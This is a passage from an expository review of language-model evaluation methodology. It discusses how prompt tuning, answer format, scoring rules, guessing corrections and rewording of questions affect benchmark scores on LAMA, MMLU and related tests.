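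AutoPrompt's score of zero on random networks doesn't rule out that its prompts supply answers to the real BERT, because random networks are hard to steer with ordinary tokens and BERT is much easier to steer. For the relation that covers positions such as bishop or pope, AutoPrompt's filler was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated". It passed the filter against cheating because it contains no proper noun and no answer. With this filler, BERT answers "bishop" for every person in the test, which scores 27% because 27% of them were bishops. The hand-written prompt scores 8%. By the lower-bound argument, BERT would know three times as much about people's offices as the first test showed, even though it gave everyone the same answer. For five other relations, AutoPrompt's prompts produce the most common answer more than 95% of the time.

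Ordinary English prompts can have the same effect on a smaller scale. One of the paraphrased prompts from Jiang and colleagues changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a". Adding "a" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, and the score doubled to 16%.

Zhong and colleagues split LAMA in two to see how much of the progress came from such patterns. The easy part holds the 10,546 facts that at least one of three controls could predict, and the hard part holds the other 23,493. The controls were the naive Bayes classifier and two copies of BERT, one partly and one wholly randomised, then fine-tuned on the training facts.

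| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Best of hand-written and paraphrased | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points over the hand-written prompts on the easy facts but only 2 on the hard ones, while OptiPrompt gained 34 and 9. OptiPrompt's 9-point gain on the hard facts is the best evidence in this literature that a better prompt can bring out stored facts. For instance, only OptiPrompt correctly placed the prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King in Ottawa; the paraphrased prompt gave London and AutoPrompt gave Montreal. Still, Zhong and colleagues caution that a fact may be guessable even if the three controls failed to guess it.

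### Right answers from untuned prompts

Most benchmark prompts are not tuned, but hand-written prompts have this problem too, because correct guesses also raise the model's score.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built WIKI-UNI, a test with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with every answer to a relation appearing equally often. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48.0% of its facts on average in LAMA and 7.8% in WIKI-UNI. A model that was retrieving facts should therefore spread its answers more evenly on WIKI-UNI. But with the original hand-written prompts, BERT-large's five most frequent answers made up 57.9% of its predictions on LAMA and 52.2% on WIKI-UNI, and its score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

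They then hid the subject's name, so that the prompt was in effect "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, BERT's answers without the name correlated strongly (above 0.6) with its answers when the name was included. The researchers use the term "prompt bias" for this tendency of a template's wording to favour certain answers whatever the subject.

On this account, a prompt may score better only because the answers it tends to produce happen to match the test's. The best example concerns where people worked. The hand-written prompt "x used to work in y" scores 11.0%, while the mined prompt "x was born in y" scores 40.3%, even though it is about birthplace. When the name is hidden, the mined prompt's answers are far closer to LAMA's mix of cities than the hand-written prompt's are.

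Cao and colleagues go too far when they conclude that earlier scores measured how well prompts fit the dataset rather than what BERT knows. In their own figures, the most common answer to a relation in WIKI-UNI covers only 1.7% of its facts on average, so BERT could not have scored 16.5% by giving one fixed answer per relation. It was using the subject's name somehow. Part of the fall may also be unrelated to how well the prompts fit the dataset, because equalising the answers gives more weight to obscure places and languages that BERT had read less about.

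A model can also use a name to guess a fact it doesn't know. *E-BERT* (2019) notes that people with Italian-sounding names often speak Italian, so a model can answer many questions about people who don't appear in its training data. The paper introduces LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), a version of LAMA that leaves out facts that a name gives away. One filter removes questions where the answer is part of the subject, such as who created the Apple Watch. Another tests the model on the parts of a person's name. If BERT identifies either "Jean" or "Marais" as a common French name, a correct answer about the actor Jean Marais is not enough to show that it knows anything about him.

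On LAMA-UHN, BERT-base scores 21.8% with hand-written prompts, below the 23.8% from always giving the most common answer for each relation. It scores 38.4% with OptiPrompt's tuned prompts, so it has some of the knowledge. But a tester using the hand-written prompts couldn't distinguish BERT from a program that gives one fixed answer for each of the 41 relations by looking only at total scores.

Finally, a model that has read the relevant text may still answer correctly for the wrong reason. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, examined three shortcuts in 32 models. A model might repeat word for word a sentence it has seen, give the answer that most often follows a phrase such as "was born in", or give the answer that most often appears near the subject, whatever the question. In their example, the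 last of these shortcuts gives the wrong birthplace for Barack Obama, because the place that appears most often with him is Chicago, but it would give the right birthplace for many other people.

They found that all three shortcuts affected the models' answers. They estimated the effects from existing data, using a causal diagram they drew up themselves, so the result depends on that diagram being right. Retraining a model on altered text would have tested the effects directly, but they didn't do this. If the diagram is right, some correct answers come from an association that would fail on a different question about the same person.

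### Why one success in forty proves little

The highest score that Jiang and colleagues report for BERT-base, 52.6%, counts a fact as known if any of the prompts for its relation produces the right answer. They call this score an "oracle" because it assumes someone who always knows which prompt to trust, and they treat it as an upper limit on what their prompts could achieve. One could argue that it is also the best lower bound on BERT's knowledge, because BERT produced each of those answers at least once.

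Suppose that a model has no idea of a fact, and that each prompt has a 1% chance of producing the right answer by luck. If 40 prompts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33.

A third of the unknown facts would count as known. If the model knew 200 facts out of 1,000, it would get credit for about 265 of the other 800 and score 46%. A tester who took this score for a lower bound would estimate the model's knowledge at more than twice its true level.

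A 1% chance of guessing right is realistic, because BERT usually produces a word of the right type, and a guess among 100 plausible cities is right 1% of the time. A blind choice among LAMA's 21,000 candidate words would be right far less often, and 40 such guesses would include a correct one only 0.2% of the time.

Real prompts are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance of a lucky success. That chance stays at 1% if all 40 prompts always produce the same guess, but rises to 40% if each produces a different one. Mined prompts vary considerably, and several are biased towards a particular answer.

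Figures from Cao and colleagues show how much the any-prompt rule could inflate scores on LAMA itself. If each relation had five prompts that ignored the subject, and each always produced a different one of the five most common answers, they would score 48.0% under this rule without using knowledge of any fact. BERT scores 52.6%. Its prompts don't ignore the subject so completely, and its score no doubt includes much real knowledge, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

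### What survives

We can repair the argument by weakening its first premise. If a model gives more correct answers than guessing and tuning could have produced, this shows that it has stored something, even though a single correct answer doesn't show that it has stored that particular fact. Three precautions make this inference workable.

The first is to choose prompts on one set of facts and score them on another. Otherwise the best prompt's score is partly due to luck. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) calculates how much luck contributes when a tester picks the best of t prompts and reports its score on the same examples. The fair comparison is with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, the probability that all t of them do is F(k)ᵗ, which can be used to compute the expected best score.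 With ten prompts and 100 two-choice questions, the score to beat rises from 50% to more than 57%. In the paper's tests, over 20% of the results that beat ordinary chance did not beat this higher baseline.

The researchers who tuned prompts for LAMA had already kept their training facts separate from the test facts, so this precaution isn't enough by itself. It removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of patterns that the two sets of facts share.

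Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, raise a different objection to using held-out facts. They tested nine models on LAMA-UHN with five solved examples in the prompt and about a dozen candidate templates per relation. The template they chose using only those five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the one that did best on held-out facts, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average template and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation (testing each example in turn with the others in the prompt) picked the best template 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

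They conclude that earlier work greatly overestimated what models can do from a few examples. That is right about the results a user with five examples will get. It doesn't invalidate a lower bound on stored knowledge, because there the tester may use as many facts as necessary to find a good prompt, provided that the prompt can't supply the answers. Choosing among a dozen plain English templates can supply very little information about the answers, apart from a bias towards common ones.

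The second precaution is to run the same procedure on a control that can't know the facts, and subtract its score from the model's. Let S be the share of facts the model gets right and C the share the control gets right. Even if the model got right everything the control did, it also got at least S − C of the facts right that the control got wrong. For OptiPrompt and the random network, the difference is 50.8 − 19.9 = 30.9 points. The hand-written prompts scored almost exactly that on the same facts, although their score includes some guesses too.

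A random network is a weak control, as AutoPrompt's score of zero showed. Splitting the facts into easy and hard ones allows a stricter control. Zhong and colleagues' breakdown by relation implies that OptiPrompt got about 7,200 of the hard facts right, which is 21% of the whole benchmark and less than half of the headline 48.6%. This figure probably underestimates what BERT-base knows, because BERT may well know who makes the Porsche Cayenne even though a program can guess it from the name, but an underestimate can still serve as a lower bound.

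The third precaution is to remove what the model could guess from names and wording. LAMA-UHN does this for names, and WIKI-UNI does it for common answers. The controls above don't detect these guesses, because a random network hasn't learned that "Jean" is a French name.

With all three in place, the result is a lower bound on how many facts a model has stored, subject to sampling error and to shortcuts nobody has thought of. It is weak evidence about any particular fact, so OptiPrompt's answer about Mackenzie King might be a lucky guess.

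Later work has adopted these corrections inconsistently. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) still gives the original reasoning, that LAMA scores are only a lower bound because a relation can usually be worded in several ways. It does not mention guesses at that point.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, adopted the tests from Cao and colleagues. They hid the subject's name and measured how evenly BERT spread its probability over its ten most probable answers, where a perfectly even spread scores about 2.3. Hand-written prompts scored 2.08, AutoPrompt 1.90 and P-tuning, a relative of OptiPrompt, 1.75, so tuning had increased the bias. The researchers then trained prompts to make the spread more even when the name is hidden. This raised P-tuning's score to 2.14 and its accuracy on LAMA from 49.4%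 to 50.4%. If tuned prompts owed most of their success to favouring certain answers, reducing that bias should have lowered their accuracy. The new prompts could still have learned patterns in names, such as the link between a car with "Chevrolet" in its name and the manufacturer Chevrolet.

*Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş et al., 2023), a survey published four years after LAMA, found it still unclear whether tuned prompts do better because they add knowledge to the model. Some may do better because they resemble the model's training text, which would be a fair way to bring out a fact. The survey recommends that testers account for both the training text and the distribution of answers in the test. The false statements that Yin and colleagues (2024) tested alongside true ones serve the same purpose, since a prompt that can draw out a falsehood as easily as a fact is not evidence that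 the model knows either.

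## How answer format, instructions and scoring rules change a score

A tester can change a model's score considerably without rewording the question, by changing the prompt's layout, the option labels, the instruction or the scoring rule.

### One model, three MMLU scores

In 2023, users of a public ranking of open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face, which runs the ranking, investigated and described its findings in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* Its staff ran three public versions of the evaluation code on the same models: the one from the benchmark's creators at Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's Harness, which the ranking used. All three gave the model five demonstrations.

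The prompts were nearly the same. HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before the question, and the Harness also put "Choices:" before the options and left out the opening line that names the subject. The scoring rules differed more:

- The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest, even if the model would really have produced some other word.
- HELM takes the model's most probable token, and anything except the right letter is wrong.
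- The Harness compares the probabilities of the four complete answers, such as "C. via hexokinase".

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The Harness scored LLaMA-65B 15 points lower than the two letter-based methods did, and it moved Falcon-40B from third place to first. The letter-based methods put GPT-NeoX-20B at about the 25% expected from guessing, but the Harness scored it 7 points higher. Perhaps GPT-NeoX assigned slightly higher probabilities to the right statements than to the wrong ones but couldn't connect them with their letters. If so, the letter-based methods missed some of its knowledge, just as the Harness missed some of LLaMA-65B's.

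Volunteers soon changed the Harness to match the original code, but this didn't make published scores comparable. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported that developers were still publishing MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompting.

### Searching for the best and worst format

The MMLU case compared only three sets of choices. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built FormatSpread, a tool to search hundreds of formats for the best and the worst.

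The first step is to describe a prompt's format as a series of fields. In "Passage: (text) || Answer: (text)", each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for text, and the two bars join the fields. A set of rules then generates equivalent formats by changing the separators, the spacing, the capitals in the descriptors and the style of any option labels, such as (A), [A] or Roman numerals. Further rules exclude layouts that nobody would write. The words and the demonstrations, including their order, stay the same.

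The second step is to find the extremes cheaply. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 answers for each task, so FormatSpread spends a limited budget on the formats that look most promising. Suppose a format has produced S right answers out of N so far. The program represents its uncertainty about the format's true accuracy by the distribution

Beta(α + S, β + N − S),

where α and β encode a starting guess. In each round it draws one possible accuracy for every format from that format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions, and updates S and N. A format with few results has a wide distribution and sometimes gets a high draw, so the program doesn't abandon it too early. Half the budget goes on finding the best format this way and the other half on finding the worst. The spread is the difference between their accuracies.

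Sclar and colleagues measured the spread between a model's best and worst scores on the same task under different prompt formats. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. The largest spread on any task was 56 points for GPT-3.5 and 76 for LLaMA-2-13B. These models are now old. The spread also grows as the tester tries more formats, because it compares the two extremes, and two formats picked at random would usually differ by much less.

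Format could change which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would win by at least 2 points under a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same format doesn't make a comparison fair.

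### Instructions and many-template testing

Rewording the instruction that introduces a task has similar effects. For *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the rewrites by hand, and kept roughly 200 versions per task. They added other tasks that already had hand-written alternatives, bringing the total to 39, and tested 20 models, collecting about 6.5 million results.

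In one task, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On another, the model T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under an equivalent one. The researchers picked that pair because its rankings agreed least, but disagreement was widespread. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every instruction ranks the models identically and approaches 0 when the rankings are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

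Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing with many instructions and summarizing the scores in a way that suits the purpose. A company building a product can pick the best instruction for each model, so it should compare the models' best scores. Someone who wants to know how well a model works for ordinary users needs its average score across instructions.

Testing 100 templates normally costs 100 times as much as testing one. PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduces this to about the cost of two ordinary runs on MMLU. With that budget, each template gets only about 2% of the questions. PromptEval fills in the rest with a statistical model borrowed from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that the language model answers question j correctly under template i is

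1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ measures how well the template works and βⱼ how hard the question is. Because all the templates share the difficulty estimates, a template that happened to receive hard questions isn't penalised for it. The method combines the real results with the predicted ones to estimate each template's score.

The output is a distribution of 100 scores. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what an unskilled user might get. All three depend on which templates the tester included.

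### The dispute over what causes the sensitivity

These results could mean that models fail to use some of what they know when the format changes, or that they answer equally well in every format but the scoring rules mark some answers incorrectly.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of the sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, they first scored the four open models by likelihood, which means comparing the probabilities of the options. They then had all seven models generate answers and used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each answer matched the key.

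On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers instead, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Switching from likelihood scoring to a model judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

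The wording of the templates may explain why likelihood scoring does so badly. One template includes the instruction to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will probably start with "I", so likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the option labels at a point where the model wasn't about to produce any of them. A judge that reads the whole reply avoids this problem.

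This comparison changes two things at once, because the model now generates text and a judge now grades it. The MATH benchmark helps separate these changes, because the models generated text under both grading methods. The rule-based grader, which could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, gave rankings as stable as the judge's, with correlations of 0.96 for both. So the grader doesn't have to be a language model, as long as the rules accept the different forms a right answer can take.

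Hua and colleagues also had three students grade 600 answers per benchmark (50 questions under each of the 12 templates), and their grades mostly matched the judge's. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of questions got the same grade under every template, but on the much harder GPQA Diamond only 52% did. This limits the argument, because the model's average can stay steady while its answers to individual questions change, if the gains and losses cancel out. Rankings of the four open models on GPQA Diamond also remained unstable, although their correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.50.

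One explanation is that a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and any change to the prompt can change the guess. This would fit the hand-graded results for SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions without answer options, where 88% of questions got the same mark throughout. A guess at an open question is rarely right, so changing it rarely changes the mark. The comparison is loose, though, because the students graded a different model's answers there. If this explanation is right, the format has little effect on facts that a model knows well, but it partly determines which other facts the model appears to know.

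### When the wording of the options decides

Even with a good template, likelihood scoring that compares the full text of the options also favours phrases that were common in the model's training text. To test this, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so the two sets should have had the same knowledge. They trained models of three sizes, from 1 to 8 billion weights, and tested each in its own language.

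Standard scoring favoured the English models by up to 3.8 points. The researchers then applied their own method, ParaEval, which gives each option up to five alternative phrasings and scores the option by its most probable one. The gaps fell to about half a point or less on all four benchmarks. The researchers also translated the English training text into Spanish and back, which changed only the wording, and trained a model on the result. On one benchmark, this model scored 4.4 points below the ordinary English model under standard scoring and 1.3 points above it under ParaEval.

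For example, on a question about ecological relationships, the smallest English model gave the right option, "parasite-host", a probability of about 1.5%. It gave "mutualism" 2.7% and so got the question wrong. Rephrasing the right option as "parasitism" raised its probability to about 61%.

Correcting for wording can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In another question, the right answer, "They slow down", was about 13 times as probable as "They speed up". When the options were rephrased as "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", they were almost equally probable, with the wrong one slightly ahead. On the benchmark these examples come from, ParaEval turned 102 of this model's wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. Standard scoring can overstate knowledge as well as hide it, since it gave the model credit for some questions only because the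 wrong options were awkwardly worded.

Like the any-prompt definition of knowledge, ParaEval counts only the best phrasing, but it does this for the wrong options as well as the right one. When Janeiro and colleagues rephrased only the right answers, the scores of four larger models rose by 5 to 9 points, mostly because the right answers had extra chances.

For those larger models, with 70 to 120 billion weights, ParaEval reduced the gap between English and Spanish scores by only 14 to 32%. The models were not trained equally in the two languages, so a large part of the remaining gap may be a real difference in ability.

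### Effects that better grading doesn't remove

Other researchers have looked for sensitivity inside the models. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models. They hid various combinations of words in a question and its options and recorded v, the log odds that the model gave to the right answer. For two words, the interaction is

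v(both words) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither),

which measures how much the words contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. The same idea extends to larger groups.

One question was which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model's choice from the correct answer, dogs, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In the case studies, 60 to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the final answer stayed the same. Larger models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive.

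*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found that in open models of up to 4 billion weights, changing the template typically affects the scores for the next token more than changing the question does.

Both studies show that format affects a model's computation, so grading can't explain all of the sensitivity. But they measure the probabilities of particular tokens, a method that Hua and colleagues consider misleading. A change in those probabilities may not change the answer a user reads.

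*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) scores generated answers and includes stronger models. It alters the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and asks the models to answer with a letter. Two of the changes keep the question's wording. Padding puts stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. The table gives the loss in points from the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

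| Model | Padding | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 14.8 |

Format effects are therefore still large in small open models, but stray characters lowered the scores of the two commercial models, both from 2025, by less than 2 points. These are worst cases, so a typical change lowers scores by less. Some of the small models' losses might come from grading, if the padding led them to reply with something other than a letter. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the prompt from ordinary randomness in the output.

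Even small effects on scores can change rankings. A single change to the prompt, including typos and other changes to the question itself, altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so a clear winner would lose its place less often.

The evidence supports Hua and colleagues' conclusion about average scores. Most of the large score swings seen in 2023 disappear with clean templates and a grader that interprets replies correctly. But the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that format hardly affects models' answers, because individual answers to hard questions still change and stray punctuation still causes errors in small models.

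### Option order

The order of the options is a format choice too. Janeiro and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models tend to favour particular labels, such as "A", whatever the option says. A model that favours "A" scores higher when more of the correct answers are labelled "A". In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which reordering the choices lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2 to 3%.

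A tester can detect such habits by asking each four-option question four times and moving the right answer to a different letter each time. A model that always picks A is right once in four. A model that guesses at random is right all four times on about 0.4% of questions, since (1/4)⁴ ≈ 0.004. Giving credit only for four right answers therefore removes nearly all lucky guesses, but it also gives no credit for facts the model knows but sometimes gets wrong because it favors one letter.

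### Correcting for guesses

Most testers ask each question in one order, so their scores include lucky guesses. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among the m options. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected score is

p = k + (1 − k)/m, which gives k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

With four options, a score of 40% implies that the model knows (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20% of the answers and that half of its right answers were guesses.

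Hugging Face adopted this kind of correction in the second version of its ranking, introduced in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* after models had reached human level on MMLU and other tests. The correction can confuse people who don't expect it. In a forum thread titled *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user measured 18.61% for Llama-2-7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options, where the ranking listed 9.57. The correction accounts for the whole difference, because (18.61 − 10)/90 is 9.57%.

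The correction is accurate only if its assumption holds. Suppose a model never knows the right answer but can always rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two. It scores 50% on average, which the formula corrects to 33%, even though the model knows none of the answers. Another model might know 40% of the answers and choose a tempting wrong option on all the other questions. It scores 40%, which the formula corrects to 20%, half of what it knows. The corrected figure can be too high or too low, so it is an estimate and not a lower bound.

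Correcting for guessing also can't make up for a poor scoring rule. Applied to LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores from 2023, the correction puts the share of answers the model knew at 52% under HELM and 32% under the Harness, although the questions were the same.

### Choosing an answer without the question

Some models can beat chance on multiple-choice tests when they see only the answer options and not the questions. Janeiro and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of such shortcuts. The right answer may be more detailed or more formal than the others, or the wrong options may show signs that a language model wrote them.

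A tester can check whether the answer options contain clues by removing the question and showing the model only the options. If the model still scores well above 25% on four-option items, the options contain clues, and 25% is too low a baseline. For example, suppose a model scores 70% with the questions and 40% without them. The ordinary correction for guessing uses the 25% baseline and gives an estimate of (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 60% known. Using 40% as the baseline lowers the estimate to (70 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 50%.

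Even this adjustment is rough, because a model that sees only the four options might work out the question and then use real knowledge to answer it. A correct answer without the question shows that the test item is flawed, but the model may still know the fact.

Removing the answer options altogether makes a test harder. On *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art history questions taken from teaching materials, models that score above 94% on multiple-choice questions can fall below 25% when they have to complete a text, and below 10% when they have to find errors in one. Guessing can explain little of this gap, since correcting for it would only lower a score of 94% on four-option questions to 92%. The models may recognise facts that they can't produce, or the open tasks may require skills that the multiple-choice questions don't. Strict grading could also widen the gap, because an answer key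 may not list every correct completion.

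## What happens when the same question is reworded

A benchmark gives each question in one wording, but people ask a model the same thing in many ways. To test the effect of wording alone, a tester can reword the question and keep the layout, instruction and scoring rule fixed. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks to find out how much scores depend on the original wording.

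### Accessibility

A question's accessibility for a given model is the probability that the model correctly answers a randomly chosen reasonable formulation of the question. Nobody can list all the reasonable formulations, so the researchers estimate accessibility as the share of tested formulations that the model answers correctly. If a model answers six of eight tested formulations correctly, the question's estimated accessibility for that model is 0.75.

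The accessibilities of all the questions in a benchmark form the model's accessibility profile. Three numbers summarise it:

- The mean accessibility is the chance of a right answer to a random question in a random formulation.
- The latent share, L, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under at least one tested formulation.
- The reliable share, R, is the share that it answers correctly under every tested formulation.

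L applies the any-prompt definition of knowledge to a small set of prompts. R does the same with the every-prompt definition but leaves out reversed questions.

Ordinary accuracy always lies between them:

R ≤ accuracy ≤ L.

Accuracy lies between R and L because the benchmark's own wording is one of the tested formulations. If a model answers a question correctly in every formulation, it also does so in the published wording, so every question that counts towards R counts towards accuracy. Every question that counts towards accuracy also counts towards L, since one correct formulation is enough for L. The difference L − R is the share of questions where the result depends on the wording.

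The inequality follows from arithmetic and would hold even for a model that guesses. Testing more formulations of the same questions can lower R and raise L, but not the reverse, so both figures are provisional.

Two more measures describe what happens over several attempts. Access@k is the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen formulations gets a right answer, and Reliable@k is the probability that all k do. For a question with accessibility A, they are

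1 − (1 − A)ᵏ and Aᵏ,

and the tester averages each over all the questions. Access@k resembles pass@k, except that the attempts use different wordings.

Suppose model A answers two of four questions correctly in every wording and never answers the other two correctly. Model B answers all four correctly in half the wordings.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accessibility | 50% | 50% |
| Latent share, L | 50% | 100% |
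| Reliable share, R | 50% | 0% |
| Access@2 | 50% | 75% |
| Reliable@2 | 50% | 25% |
| Access@5 | 50% | 97% |
| Reliable@5 | 50% | 3% |

Model A scores 50% on this benchmark however its questions are worded, while Model B could score anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on the wordings chosen. Model B suits a programmer who can rephrase a question and retry until an answer passes automatic checks, while Model A suits a company that feeds answers straight into other software without human review.

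The researchers have a limited number of formulations, so they count groups of them, as Chen and colleagues do for pass@k. If six of eight formulations succeed, 6 of the 56 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of Reliable@5 for that question is 6/56, or about 11%. Access@5 is 100%, because any group of five must include at least one success.

### Writing and checking the formulations

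A reworded question is useful only if it still has the same answer. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each question using cues that specified either a change of structure, such as a new clause order or a shorter sentence, or a style, such as formal, casual or polite. They discarded rewrites that shared more than 80% of their words with the original.

Two other models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether each rewrite meant the same as the original. A separate program checked that each version logically implied the other. The researchers kept only questions with at least five valid formulations. This left 106 to 902 questions per benchmark, with a median of 7 to 10 formulations per question. Five people also judged 1,072 pairs of formulations from three of the benchmarks and agreed with the automatic checks on 97 to 98% of them.

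That is a high rate for single pairs, but R requires success on every formulation, so one faulty rewrite can cause a model to fail a question. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, people disagreed with the checks on 2.3% of pairs. If all of those rewrites had changed the meaning and the errors were spread at random, about 13% of questions with six rewrites would have at least one faulty rewrite (1 − 0.977⁶ ≈ 0.13). Some of the sensitivity to wording on GSM8K may therefore come from faulty rewrites.

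### How wide the band is

The table gives medians over the 18 to 21 models tested on each benchmark, all run with thinking turned off and greedy decoding. Each column is a separate median, so the last column is not exactly L minus R. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems than GSM8K, and BFCL tests whether a model calls a software tool correctly.

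| Benchmark | Accuracy | R | L | Depends on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

On TruthfulQA, rewording could change the result for more than half of the questions. By the same calculation, faulty rewrites would affect about 15% of the questions, too few to explain that figure. The figure for SimpleQA is low, at 6%, only because most models failed most of its questions in every wording. A typical model got few questions right in any wording, and it got hardly any of those right in every wording.

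These results make a wrong answer weaker evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. When the median model failed a GSM8K question in the published wording, it answered correctly under at least one other formulation 64% of the time, and under most formulations 28% of the time. The figures are 56% and 13% on TruthfulQA, and 35% and 9% on BFCL. Success under most formulations is the better evidence of ability, because one success among several attempts may be luck.

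Rewording also turned right answers into wrong ones. Of the questions that the median model answered correctly in the published wording, it failed at least one other formulation on 18% in GSM8K, 23% in BFCL and 65% in TruthfulQA. On about 15% of TruthfulQA questions and 11% of MMLU questions, the published wording gave the opposite result from most formulations, so someone studying a model's errors one by one would draw the wrong conclusions from those questions.

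On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses inflate the latent share just as they inflate pass@k. A model that guessed at random among four options, separately for each of seven formulations, would be right at least once on about 87% of the questions (1 − 0.75⁷ ≈ 0.87), which is also the median L on MMLU. Real models clearly know much of what MMLU tests, since their median R is 46% and pure guessing would bring R close to zero. But luck must account for some of the gap between accuracy and L.

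### Rewording compared with resampling

A model's output varies from run to run even when the wording stays the same, so the researchers tested whether rewording a question adds to that variation. They gave four models about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, phrasing each question seven ways and sampling five answers per wording at temperature 0.7.

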